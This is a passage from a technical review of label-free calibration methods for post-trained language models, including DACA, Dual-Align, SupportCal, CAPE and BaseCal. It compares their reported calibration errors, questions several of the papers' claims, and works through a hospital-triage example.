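| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
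| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7% | 32.9% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8% | 36.7% | 16.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

Dual-Align removes at least half of the error that DACA leaves, and on two models it matches a temperature fitted with about 4,200 labels. For Llama, Dual-Align's ECE was between 1.4% and 3.4% across the four prompt instructions, always well below DACA's. Dual-Align doesn't always reduce maximum calibration error. For Qwen2.5-14B, this error was 8.9% with DACA and 11.2% with Dual-Align.

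The gains are much smaller for two other sizes of Qwen2.5. At 7B, DACA reduced ECE from 20.7% to 10.3% and Dual-Align reduced it to 9.4%, a difference that could be noise. At 32B, DACA reduced it from 11.3% to 11.0% and Dual-Align to 9.2%. Luo, Wang and colleagues don't give labelled results for these two models, so it's unclear how much a better temperature could have reduced the remaining error. The same table mistakenly gives the 14B model's uncorrected ECE as 23.8%. The main results give 16.7% for that model and list the 23.8% figure, with the same decimals and error margin, for Gemma-3-27B.

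On MedMCQA, Dual-Align has a small advantage over DACA for Llama-3.1-8B (4.7% against 5.1%) and Qwen2.5-14B (3.5% against 4.9%). Its advantage is large for Gemma-3-27B (12.9% against 26.9%), but DACA's 26.9% is far above the 3.9% that Luo, Lin and colleagues reported. In the original DACA experiments, they also reduced the same model's figure from 28.9% to 4.8% using DACA's filter with vector scaling. Both the 3.9% and the 4.8% are far below Dual-Align's 12.9%. If the setup made Gemma's base model a poor reference, Dual-Align may have been less affected than DACA. That would be useful, but it isn't evidence that Dual-Align beats a DACA that works properly. The same problem may affect the Gemma result on MMLU.

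A good result is also weak evidence about the mechanism. The temperature-based methods in this comparison each fit one temperature per model, so Dual-Align's lower ECE means only that its temperature was closer to the best one. If DACA's temperatures were mostly too high or mostly too low, any change that moved them the other way would have improved the results. The diagnosis distinguishes two kinds of error, but one temperature can't correct them separately.

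### Which parts of the method matter

The ablations, which remove or replace parts of the method, give more insight into why it works. All of them use Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU:

| Variant | ECE |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 10.8% |
| KL term only, on all questions | 10.3% |
| DACA | 7.8% |
| Process loss only, on all questions | 6.1% |
| KL term on agreement questions, process loss on disagreement questions | 5.5% |
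| Full Dual-Align | 2.9% |

The process loss clearly contributes something. Alone it did slightly better than DACA, though its ECE varied by about two points between runs.

The simple split in the fifth row follows the diagnosis most literally. It matches confidence where the paper finds confidence drift and aligns the process where it finds process drift. Its error is almost twice that of the full method, which also applies part of the KL term to disagreement questions. If matching final outputs were purely harmful on those questions, the split should have had the lower error. This result is consistent with Luo, Lin and colleagues' evidence that some disagreement questions are useful for the fit.

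A second set of ablations replaced the peak divergence layer with a fixed starting layer for every question:

| Start of process alignment | ECE |
|---|---|
| One quarter of the way through the network | 4.7% |
| Halfway | 4.9% |
| Three quarters | 2.8% |
| Peak divergence layer of each question | 2.4% |

The results suggest that a late start helps, but not that the exact point of divergence matters. Luo, Wang and colleagues conclude that finding the layer separately for each question is critical, but the last two rows differ by about half a point, which is less than the variation between runs. The full method scores 2.38% here and 2.87% in the first set of ablations, although the model, dataset and method are supposed to be the same. At 2.87%, it would do marginally worse than the fixed layer.

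### The theoretical bound

Luo, Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that aligning ISE limits calibration error. They measure the error as the average squared difference between a smoothed version of confidence and the true probability that the answer is correct, and derive

calibration error at T ≤ average of [weight × process loss at T] + C

where C doesn't depend on the temperature. Lowering the process loss therefore lowers a ceiling on the error, but C may be large, and nothing in the proof shows that it is small.

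The bound depends on strong assumptions, including that each question has its own ideal positive temperature, at which the model's confidence would equal its chance of being right. But no positive temperature can lower a confidence from above 50% to below 50% in the smoothed version that the proof uses. The assumption therefore excludes some of the most important questions for a calibration method, those on which the model is more than 50% confident but has less than a 50% chance of being right.

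A further assumption links the ideal temperature to the base model's ISE. This is the only place where the theory connects the base model to correctness, and the proof never uses it. The base model's ISE enters in the last step, where the proof adds and subtracts it inside a square. The same algebra would work with any other number, including a random one, because C grows to absorb the mismatch. So the theorem gives no reason to think that the base model is a good reference. (The last step also needs a factor of 2 that is missing from the printed inequality. Adding it doubles the bound and changes nothing else.)

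### How far to trust the logit lens

Other research supports using the logit lens as a rough guide, and *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) makes the best case for it. Researchers often train a separate classifier, or probe, to read an answer from a hidden state, but a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The logit lens adds no trained parts, so if it finds the right answer, the hidden state already contains that answer in the form the model later uses to produce its output.

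A failure to find the answer is much harder to interpret. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens struggled on several models, including BLOOM and OPT 125M, and that the kind of information it extracts varies between models and between layers. It also systematically gives some tokens less probability than the final layer does. The paper proposes the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. Luo, Wang and colleagues use the logit lens and don't check whether the jump at the middle layer remains with a better lens.

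*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that no lens of this kind shows cause and effect. According to *PatchLens* (2026), later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and the model may rely on information that never appears as a top token. A more recent study of post-training, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), used a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, to compare the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of Olmo 3 7B. It treats the readouts purely as descriptions, and the same caution applies to Dual-Align's curves.

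*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens to find the layer at which a model's prediction settles. In several models, including Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version, predictions tended to settle later when the answer was wrong. The relationship was consistent but weak, with 97% of the correlations positive and 80% below 0.3. Middle layers may therefore carry information that helps a little in predicting errors.

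Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, found that several open models adjust their confidence on MMLU in the later layers, after they have settled on an answer. They also found that shifting the hidden state slightly along a particular direction improved ECE without reducing accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a readout because they changed the hidden state and measured the effect. It supports the idea behind confidence drift, that a model's confidence can change while its decision stays the same.

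### What post-training changes inside the model

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied the same pair of Llama-3.1-8B models using a method that does test cause and effect. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one part of its hidden state with the corresponding part from a true statement. If the model's verdict moved towards "true", that part carried relevant knowledge. The important locations were almost identical in the base and instruction-tuned models, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets.

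They then copied hidden states from one model into the other. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training seems to keep the base model's representations of facts and add new ones. The direction in the hidden state that separates true from false statements hardly changed, while the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed a lot.

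These results make it less likely that post-training generally gives a model a fundamentally different way of recalling facts. They don't rule out process drift, because Du and colleagues used simple statements on which the two models probably agree. MMLU questions the models answer differently may depend on the new representations.

The cause of confidence drift is also unknown. Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which scale the logits up or down with little effect on their order, much like a built-in temperature. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so these neurons don't seem to explain the post-trained model's inflated confidence.

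Copying hidden states between models could also test process drift directly. When the models disagree on a question, a researcher could insert the base model's hidden state into the post-trained model just before the peak divergence layer, and then again just after it. If the post-trained model kept its own answer in the first case but switched to the base model's answer in the second, the models would have diverged at that layer in a way that affects the answer. If it already switched in the first case, they must have diverged earlier than the logit lens suggests. Even a clear result would explain only the choice of answer, so the researcher would still have to show that questions with such a split need a different confidence correction.

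## Using the disagreements instead of discarding them

DACA discards every question on which the two models disagree, a median of 28.9% of MedMCQA and 46.7% of MathQA. SupportCal, by Luo, Lin and colleagues, keeps these questions and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. Like DACA, it fits a single temperature. Its gains over DACA are modest but consistent. A team could also fit a separate temperature for disagreement questions, but it would then have to keep running the base model after deployment.

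### Putting the questions back

Luo, Lin and colleagues gradually added the disagreement questions back to DACA's fit at full weight, and average ECE was lowest when roughly 40% to 60% of them were included.

The experiment doesn't show that some disagreement questions are more useful than others, because the curve could look the same if all of them were equally informative. If the team picked the questions at random, restoring half of them at full weight would have about the same effect as restoring all of them at half weight.

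The team also restored the questions with SupportCal's weights. This time the error kept falling until all of them were back.

### How SupportCal sets the weights

SupportCal starts from a ratio called relative support:

relative support = reference's probability for the post-trained model's answer / reference's highest probability

The ratio is close to 1 if the reference model gives the post-trained model's answer almost as much probability as its own top answer, and close to 0 if it gives that answer almost none. SupportCal computes the ratio using the post-trained model's own base model as the reference, then using each of one to four other base models of similar size. The average over the other base models is the corroboration. A disagreement question's weight is its relative support multiplied by its corroboration, and every agreement question has a weight of 1.

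Here are two disagreement questions, one on which the base model clearly rejects the post-trained model's answer and one on which it is nearly undecided:

| | Clear rejection | Near tie |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Base model's probability for its own answer | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Relative support | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| Corroboration from other base models | 0.5 | 0.8 |
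| Weight | 0.11 | 0.71 |

SupportCal then finds the temperature with the lowest weighted average divergence:

loss(T) = [sum of weight × KL(p‖q)] / [sum of weights]

The target p is still the distribution of the model's own base model. The other base models affect only the weights.

These weights change which questions most influence the temperature. The post-trained logits in the earlier examples are 6, 2, 1 and 0, and at DACA's temperature of 2.47 the rescaled model's mean logit is 4.60. If the base model gives the last two options probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05 in both examples, the mean under the reference is 2.40 for the clear rejection and 3.40 for the near tie, which leaves gaps of 2.20 and 1.20. With equal weights, the clear rejection would pull the temperature up almost twice as hard as the near tie. With SupportCal's weights, the pulls are about 0.24 and 0.85, so the near tie has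 more influence.

In the ten-question pool, all three disagreement questions are clear rejections. If each has a weight of 0.11, the fitted temperature is 2.60 and the model's confidence is 68.5%. Naive alignment gives 57.2%, so the weights prevent most of the overshoot. But DACA's 70.5% is slightly closer to the true accuracy of 74.5%. DACA's temperature is already too high in this pool, and SupportCal raises it further. Since adding disagreement questions usually raises the temperature, SupportCal should help mainly where DACA leaves a model overconfident.

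### Results

Luo, Lin and colleagues tested SupportCal on MedMCQA, MathQA and TweetEval Sentiment, where the model decides whether a tweet is negative, neutral or positive. The table gives the average ECE over models, using two extra references for MedMCQA and TweetEval and one for MathQA:

| Dataset | Models | Uncorrected | CAPE | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 12 | 31.93% | 17.96% | 6.65% | 5.07% |
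| MathQA | 7 | 26.35% | 7.53% | 7.79% | 5.70% |
| TweetEval Sentiment | 6 | – | – | 16.59% | 15.06% |

SupportCal had a lower ECE than DACA on every model in all three tests. But with two extra references on MathQA, its ECE was 0.03 points higher than DACA's on one of the seven models. Otherwise, changing the number of references had little effect, shifting no model's ECE by more than 0.2 points on the two main datasets.

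The gain varies a lot between models. SupportCal reduced Gemma3-4B's ECE on MedMCQA from 9.2% to 2.9%, and Yi-1.5-9B's on MathQA from 19.8% to 11.3%. The Yi model alone accounts for more than half of the average improvement on MathQA, while the gain for Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B was less than 0.1 percentage points.

Differences between experimental setups can be larger than these gains. With DACA, Qwen2.5-14B had an ECE of 2.8% on MathQA in Luo and colleagues' test and 6.1% in a later test by Luo, Lin and colleagues. Its uncorrected ECE was 32.8% in the first test and 24.5% in the second.

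On TweetEval, every model still had an ECE above 11% after SupportCal. The base models may be poor references for this task, but the paper doesn't report their calibration error on it. The paper also doesn't compare SupportCal with labelled temperature scaling on any dataset, so it's unclear how much of the remaining error a better temperature could remove.

### Whether the individual weights matter

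SupportCal could work because it picks out the informative disagreement questions, or just because it includes all of them at a reduced weight. A fit that gives every disagreement question the same weight, say 0.3, would help separate these explanations. Luo, Lin and colleagues don't report one.

The weights go in the intended direction. Disagreement questions that would have an infinite best temperature if fitted alone received a lower average weight than the other disagreement questions, at 0.24 versus 0.37 on MedMCQA and 0.19 versus 0.32 on MathQA. The separation is fairly weak, though, because the questions most likely to cause overshoot still have around 60% of the weight of the others.

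The paper also compares SupportCal with a version that uses relative support alone as the weight:

| Dataset | Model | DACA | Relative support only | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1.6% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| MedMCQA | Yi-1.5-9B | 2.7% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| MathQA | Llama-3-8B | 6.6% | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| MathQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 6.1% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| MathQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 7.5% | 9.2% | 7.4% |

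On all five models, relative support alone did worse than discarding the disagreement questions. Luo, Lin and colleagues chose these models to illustrate the value of corroboration, so the table doesn't show how often this happens, or that the other base models supply useful information. Corroboration is never above 1, so multiplying by it lowers the total weight of the disagreement questions. If relative support alone gave them too much weight, multiplying by a constant 0.5 might also have helped.

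### How much other base models can corroborate

For each post-trained model, SupportCal chooses extra references from a pool of base models of similar size. It picks the combination that gives the post-trained model's answers the highest average relative support on the disagreement questions. Because the score is a plain average, this is the same as scoring each candidate separately and taking the highest scorers.

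This rule selects references because they support the post-trained model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. It also favours uninformative references. A model that gives all four options 25% has a relative support of 1 for any answer, so it would beat every informative candidate. Luo, Lin and colleagues add corroboration partly because a base model with a nearly flat distribution can produce misleadingly high relative support. But corroboration uses the same ratio, so it has the same flaw.

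In practice, choosing the references may do little harm. The pool for larger models contains only five base models, including the post-trained model's own, so a fit with four extra references uses all the others and involves no selection. On MedMCQA, the results of that fit were within 0.2 points of those with the two most supportive references.

Even well-informed references make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also analysed 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. The rate was roughly 7 points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. SupportCal excludes a model's own base model from the pool, but not the base model's close relatives. For example,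 Llama-3.1-8B's answers can count as corroboration for those of a model trained from Llama-3-8B.

Models can also agree for reasons unrelated to the question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* lists a shared preference for an option's position as one possible cause. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the text. However, it came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and the smallest model in SupportCal's pools has 4 billion parameters. To rule this out, a team could shuffle the options separately for each reference.

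### CAPE as a rival

CAPE needs no base model. It averages the post-trained model's predictions over reordered options. Suppose a model picks an option with 97% confidence in three orders, but in the fourth it picks another and gives the original only 1%. Its average confidence in the original option is 73%. Averaging therefore lowers confidence in answers that change with the order but not in answers that stay the same, which no single temperature can do.

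On average, CAPE has a higher ECE than SupportCal on both question-answering datasets, by a wide margin on MedMCQA. But it did better on three of the seven MathQA models and one of the twelve MedMCQA models, and the differences were large:

| Dataset | Model | CAPE | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA | Llama-3-8B | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| MathQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 2.1% | 7.4% |
| MathQA | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.6% | 4.7% |
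| MedMCQA | Yi-1.5-34B | 4.6% | 10.3% |

Apart from the extra runs in deployment, CAPE's main weakness is its uneven results. A team without labels can't tell in advance whether CAPE will work well on its model. Averaging can also change the answer, so CAPE's ECE may be computed on slightly different answers from SupportCal's.

### A separate temperature for disagreement questions

SupportCal still applies the same temperature to agreement and disagreement questions, although they may need very different ones. In the ten-question pool, the right temperature was about 1.7 for agreement questions and 4.5 for disagreement questions. A team could instead fit a separate temperature to each group, but the disagreement questions would need a new target, because matching the base model on them makes the confidence far too low.

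The right target is the accuracy of the post-trained model's answer, which is the product of two factors:

target = P(either model's answer is right) × P(the post-trained model's answer is the right one, if either is)

If one of the two answers is right 85% of the time, and the post-trained model's answer is the right one in 60% of those cases, the target is 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.51. The formula is exact because two different answers to the same question can't both be right. It also fixes the basic fault of naive alignment, since the target is now the probability that the post-trained model's answer is right.

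A target of 0.51 would suit the ten-question pool, because the post-trained model is right on 50% of the disagreement questions there. It requires a temperature of about 4.3. If the hospital group uses that temperature on the disagreement questions and DACA's 2.47 on the others, the post-trained model's confidence will be 51% where the models disagree and 70.5% where they agree. A group that acts only on answers with confidence above 65% will then act on the seven agreement questions and send the other three to a doctor. Neither naive alignment nor DACA could separate the two groups of questions this way.

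Despite this improvement, ECE rises from 4.0% with DACA to about 10.5%, because the model is still 14.5 points underconfident on the agreement questions and overconfidence on the others no longer offsets it. The Brier score does improve, from 0.192 to 0.179. A correction with two temperatures therefore also needs a good target on agreement questions.

The second factor is hard to estimate without labels. Suppose the base model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability of 0.15 and its own answer 0.70. Their sum, 0.85, is a reasonable estimate of the first factor. Using the base model for the second factor as well gives 0.15/0.85, or 18%, which brings the target back to 0.15, as in naive alignment. The post-trained model's logits for the two answers, 6 and 2, give a second factor of 98% and a target of 0.83. The true accuracy in the pool is 50%, far from both targets. Without labels,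 the group would need a better estimate of the second factor than either model provides alone.

There is some evidence that disagreement between models helps identify errors. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested five instruction-tuned models on ten tasks with long answers. When a model kept giving the same answer, other models disagreed with it more often if the answer was wrong. Adding a measure of this disagreement made it easier to decide which answers to withhold. The study compared these models with one another, not with their base models, but it supports treating questions on which models agree differently from those on which they disagree.

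### What a calibrated reference can prove

The difficulty of estimating the second factor is one case of a more general limit. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which a calibrated reference guarantees that a correction will improve another model, whatever the correct answers are.

In an example from Kong and colleagues, one forecaster gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, an average of 40%. A reference forecaster, which is calibrated, always gives 50%, so the first forecaster's average must be 10 points too low. Raising its forecasts to 20% and 80% lowers the average squared error by 0.01, however the successes are divided between the two halves. Kong and colleagues proved that such an improvement can be guaranteed only if no possible set of outcomes would make both forecasters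 calibrated. Their method then makes the smallest change that removes this contradiction.

The same reasoning applies to the post-trained model and its base model. Suppose that the base model is always 70% confident, that 70% of its answers are right, and that the two models agree on 90% of the questions. The post-trained model can be right on at most 70% of the questions by giving the same correct answer, and on another 10% by being right where the models disagree. A confidence above 80% must be too high. In general,

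highest possible accuracy = 1 − |base model's confidence − agreement rate|

In the ten-question pool, the base model's confidence and the agreement rate are both 70%, so the limit is 100%. If the options are in random order, so that the letters carry no information, the post-trained model's accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Its confidence of 97% is within that range, so the method would leave it unchanged. Even if all the base model's option probabilities were calibrated, rather than just its confidence in its own answer, the range would only narrow to 40–85%. DACA, Dual-Align and SupportCal all pick one value from a range like this, so each relies on some assumption beyond a calibrated reference.

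Kong and colleagues tested their method on three models with about 8 billion parameters. MMLU-Redux is a re-checked version of MMLU. The table gives the ECE:

| Dataset | Model | Uncorrected | DACA | Kong and colleagues | Labelled temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen3-8B | 12.7% | 9.9% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| MMLU-Redux | Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 4.5% | 13.4% | 3.6% |
| MMLU-Redux | Ministral-3-8B | 16.6% | 9.1% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
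| CommonsenseQA | Qwen3-8B | 13.6% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.0% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 4.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | Ministral-3-8B | 16.9% | 16.7% | 5.7% | 11.1% |

The method clearly beats DACA in three comparisons, ties in one, and loses on both datasets for Llama-3.1-8B. Kong and colleagues attribute the losses to the Llama base model, which gives unusually many low-confidence answers. The method may also lose there because it lowers confidence only as far as the reference requires. It beats labelled scaling in three of the six comparisons, which is possible because it can adjust each confidence level separately instead of fitting one temperature.

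The guarantee requires a perfectly calibrated reference. If the base model is miscalibrated, the guaranteed gain shrinks with the square root of its calibration error and can disappear.

### One temperature or two

The methods differ in what they fit and what they assume:

| | SupportCal | Two temperatures | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it fits | One temperature for all questions | A separate temperature for disagreement questions | A new confidence for each combination of answer and confidence |
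| Main assumption about the reference | Its option probabilities are a good target even on disagreement questions, especially where other base models support the post-trained model's answer | Comparing it with the post-trained model shows how often either is right, and which one | Its confidence in its own answer matches its accuracy |
| Base model needed in deployment | No | Yes | No |

SupportCal is the smaller change to DACA. Even if its weights are poor, its temperature is still fitted mostly to agreement questions, so it probably won't be far from DACA's. Separate temperatures for agreement and disagreement questions could achieve more, because they can correct opposite errors on the two kinds of question, but they could also do more harm. If the team overestimates how often the post-trained model is right when the two models disagree, it will make that model overconfident on the questions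 that most need a doctor's attention.

The choice may depend on how much computation each method takes in deployment. To know which of two temperatures to use, the hospital group has to run the base model on every new question. If it already does this to send disagreements to a doctor, a second temperature adds almost no computation and, with a good target, gives the doctor a better idea of how likely each answer is to be right. If the group wants to fit a correction once and then run only the assistant, it can use SupportCal. It would first have to run its calibration questions through up to eight other base models, because SupportCal needs outputs from all the candidates to choose among them.

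## Free-form answers and models that reason before answering

The methods described so far need a fixed list of options. If the hospital group lets its assistant give the most likely diagnosis in its own words, there are no longer four logits to rescale. The group can still use the base model, either by turning each answer into a yes-or-no question or by having the base model assign probabilities to the answer's tokens. The evidence for both approaches comes mostly from short factual answers. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the base model's confidence was close to useless in a direct test.

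### Why option probabilities don't carry over

Unlike an option letter, a free-form answer usually has several tokens, and many different strings can express the same answer. For example, a base model might assign a probability of 0.30 to "type 2 diabetes", 0.25 to "T2DM" and 0.20 to "diabetes mellitus type 2". The total probability of that diagnosis is then 0.75, although no single string has a probability above 0.30.

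DACA's filter also stops working because it compares the two models' top tokens. If the assistant began with "The" and the base model with "Type", the filter would count them as disagreeing even if both went on to name the same disease. Tan and colleagues note that the two models rarely generate identical tokens in free-form answers, so they compare their method with DACA only on multiple-choice questions.

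The group could instead fit a temperature to the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary, one position at a time. But many tokens in a written answer reflect grammar and style, so the temperature would mostly correct the assistant's confidence in its phrasing.

### Asking whether the answer is correct

P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 paper, turns any answer into a question with two options. The team gives a model the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the logits of "Yes" and "No". If d is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", then

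confidence = 1 / [1 + exp(−d/T)]

and the team can fit the temperature T as before. Without a correction, P(True) is unreliable. When Tan and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its ECE was higher than that of the average token probability on four of five datasets.

Luo and colleagues combined P(True) with DACA on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. A question counts as an agreement question if both models prefer "Yes" or both prefer "No". The filter matters even more here than with four options, because every disagreement question with two options pushes the temperature towards infinity. They used one base model for each family, Qwen2.5-32B or Llama-3-70B, whatever the size of the assistant:

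| Post-trained model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score after | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.9% | 6.2% | 0.253 | 0.701 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.2% | 25.4% | 0.331 | 0.918 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 31.0% | 5.2% | 0.252 | 0.698 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.2% | 17.5% | 0.277 | 0.754 |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.6% | 11.2% | 0.271 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3-70B | 42.5% | 17.0% | 0.278 | 0.761 |
| A constant 50% | – | – | 0.250 | 0.693 |

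ECE for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fell from 31.0% to 5.2%, but assigning 50% confidence to every answer would have given a slightly better Brier score and log loss. The same is true of the other five models. A very high temperature could produce the 32B result, because it would move every confidence close to 50%, and ECE would then be low whenever about half of the answers were right.

DACA's filter doesn't rule this out. For an agreement question with two options, the best temperature is d divided by the base model's logit difference, so the temperature is very high when the base model is nearly undecided. For example, if the assistant gives "Yes" 98% (d = 3.9) and the base model gives it 55% (a difference of 0.2), the best temperature is about 19. Luo and colleagues don't report the temperatures for this test, so this explanation is a guess.

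They also don't specify whose answer the base model assesses. If each model assessed its own answer, the two models could agree on "Yes" for different answers. A team that tries this method should have both models assess the assistant's answer.

### Scoring the answer with the base model

BaseCal, which Tan and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2026, needs neither options nor a yes-or-no question. In the simpler version, BaseCal-ReEval, the assistant writes its answer, and the team then runs the base model on the question followed by that answer. At each position, the base model gives a probability to the token that the assistant actually wrote. For an answer of n tokens,

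confidence = (1/n) × sum over tokens of P_base(token | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

The base model doesn't generate anything, so this takes one extra run per answer. BaseCal-Proj avoids even that by estimating the base model's final hidden states from the assistant's. The team first runs both models on the same questions and answers, then fits a matrix W and a vector c that minimise

average over tokens of ‖W·h_post + c − h_base‖²

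where h_post and h_base are the two models' final hidden states at the same position. Tan and colleagues used up to 10,000 unlabelled questions per dataset for this. In deployment, the team multiplies the estimated state by the base model's unembedding matrix U:

confidence = (1/n) × sum over tokens of softmax(U·(W·h_post + c))[token]

The answer itself doesn't change, because the assistant still generates it from its original hidden states.

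DACA rescales the assistant's own confidence, whereas BaseCal replaces it with the base model's probability for the assistant's answer. BaseCal can lower the confidence of one answer and raise that of another. It needs no agreement filter because the probability is always for the answer the assistant gave. However, the team needs the base model, or the map and the unembedding matrix, for every new question.

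On a multiple-choice question, the answer is one letter, and BaseCal-ReEval returns the base model's probability for that letter. In the ten-question pool, this would be 70% on the seven agreement questions and 15% on the three disagreement questions. The hospital group would act on the seven agreement answers and send the other three to a doctor, as it wants to. But the assistant is right on 85% of the agreement questions and 50% of the disagreement questions, so the ECE would be 21%, compared with 4% after DACA.

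Real models did better than this. On MMLU, BaseCal-ReEval had a lower ECE and a lower Brier score than DACA for all three models that Tan and colleagues tested. Its ECE was 3.8% against DACA's 4.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.9% against 7.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 4.7% against 5.6% for Olmo2-7B. On real disagreement questions, the base model's probability for the assistant's answer is probably closer to the truth than in the pool.

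### BaseCal's results on free-form questions

The table gives the ECE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the four free-form datasets. "Uncorrected" means the assistant's own average token probability.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | P(True) | BaseCal-Proj | BaseCal-ReEval | Labelled temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17.3% | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| WebQuestions | 38.3% | 45.8% | 20.9% | 18.7% | 9.3% |
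| Natural Questions | 45.3% | 44.4% | 24.9% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| SQuAD | 52.6% | 55.3% | 31.3% | 29.6% | 9.1% |

On TriviaQA, BaseCal does nearly as well as a temperature fitted on the whole labelled training set. On the other three datasets, it removes roughly half of the calibration error, leaving an error of 19 to 31 points. The SQuAD result is partly due to the test setup. SQuAD questions are about particular passages, but Tan and colleagues' prompt contains only the question, so some questions may have no clear answer.

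BaseCal-ReEval has an average ECE of 16.4% across five datasets and three models. The best other method that uses no labels, in which the model states its confidence in words, averages 28.7%. BaseCal also improves with model size. For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, the ECE of BaseCal-ReEval falls from 11.2% at 7B to 4.4% at 72B.

BaseCal-Proj transfers well to new questions. When Tan and colleagues trained the map on one free-form dataset and tested it on another, its average ECE was no higher than when they used the same dataset for both. The ECE of labelled temperature scaling rose by almost nine points. However, the map's error was already much higher than temperature scaling's on three of the four datasets, so it had less room to rise.

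The form of the map affects calibration, and a team can't predict how without labels. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA from 13.9% to 5.0%, but raised that of Llama-3.1-8B from 3.9% to 15.3%. BaseCal-ReEval doesn't require this choice, so it is safer for a team that has the compute for the extra run.

### Why an average token probability measures wording too

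Once a model has written the first part of a long name, the rest is nearly certain. Suppose the assistant's diagnosis is "granulomatosis with polyangiitis" and takes seven tokens. If the base model gives the first token a probability of 30% and each of the other six 98%, BaseCal's confidence is the average, 88%. If the base model also gives 30% to a one-token diagnosis, BaseCal's confidence in that diagnosis is 30%. The base model gives both diagnoses about the same probability, but BaseCal's confidence differs by 58 points because one name is longer.

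Multiplying the probabilities would give the long name about 27%, which is much closer to 30%. But a product shrinks as the answer gets longer, even when every token is reasonable. An average avoids this. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) notes that one improbable token also moves an average less than a product. That is a disadvantage when that token determines whether the answer is right.

Wording can also make the confidence too low. If the base model splits its probability between "type 2 diabetes" and "T2DM", each wording gets less than the total for the diagnosis. An assistant with a chatty style would add tokens that are likely or unlikely under the base model for reasons unrelated to medicine. Tan and colleagues limited these effects by asking for brief answers and showing five examples.

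Averaging token probabilities may help explain why BaseCal works worse on harder datasets. The average can only be as low as 20% if most tokens are improbable, which is rare in fluent text, so the score stays high even on datasets where most answers are wrong. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the base models might instead be overconfident on those questions.

There is also little theoretical reason to expect an average token probability to be calibrated. The evidence from Nakkiran and colleagues is about the share of sampled answers that have the same meaning. In the diabetes example, that share would be 75%, whichever wording the model used.

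### Confidence before and after reasoning

Many assistants now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This creates two different questions about confidence, which Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, separate:

before reasoning: P(correct | question)

after reasoning: P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

The probability before reasoning is the model's chance of solving the problem, while the probability after reasoning is the chance that the particular answer it reached is correct. Finlay and colleagues trained two models to state both numbers. They rewarded each model for matching the early number to the share of its attempts that were correct, and the late number to whether the current attempt was correct. When they swapped the two targets, the ECE of the late number was higher on all three datasets that differed from the training data. For the larger model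 on GPQA, it rose from 2.5% to 14.3%. This training requires an answer key, so it isn't an alternative to DACA, but the result suggests that the distinction between the two probabilities matters in practice.

A base model gives neither of these probabilities. If the team shows it only the question and the final answer, its probability reflects how likely it would be to write that answer without reasoning. Suppose a well-calibrated base model can solve 10% of a set of maths problems without reasoning, and the assistant solves 90% after reasoning. The base model might give the assistant's answers a probability of about 10%, which matches its own accuracy but is far below the assistant's. The same mismatch affects naive alignment on disagreement questions, but reasoning can make it much larger.

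If the team also includes the reasoning, the base model's probability largely measures whether the answer follows from the text. For example, an assistant might write "17 × 24 = 340 + 78 = 418" and then answer 418. The right answer is 408, because 17 × 4 is 68, not 78. But almost any language model would give 418 a probability near 100% as the final answer, because the text has just stated it.

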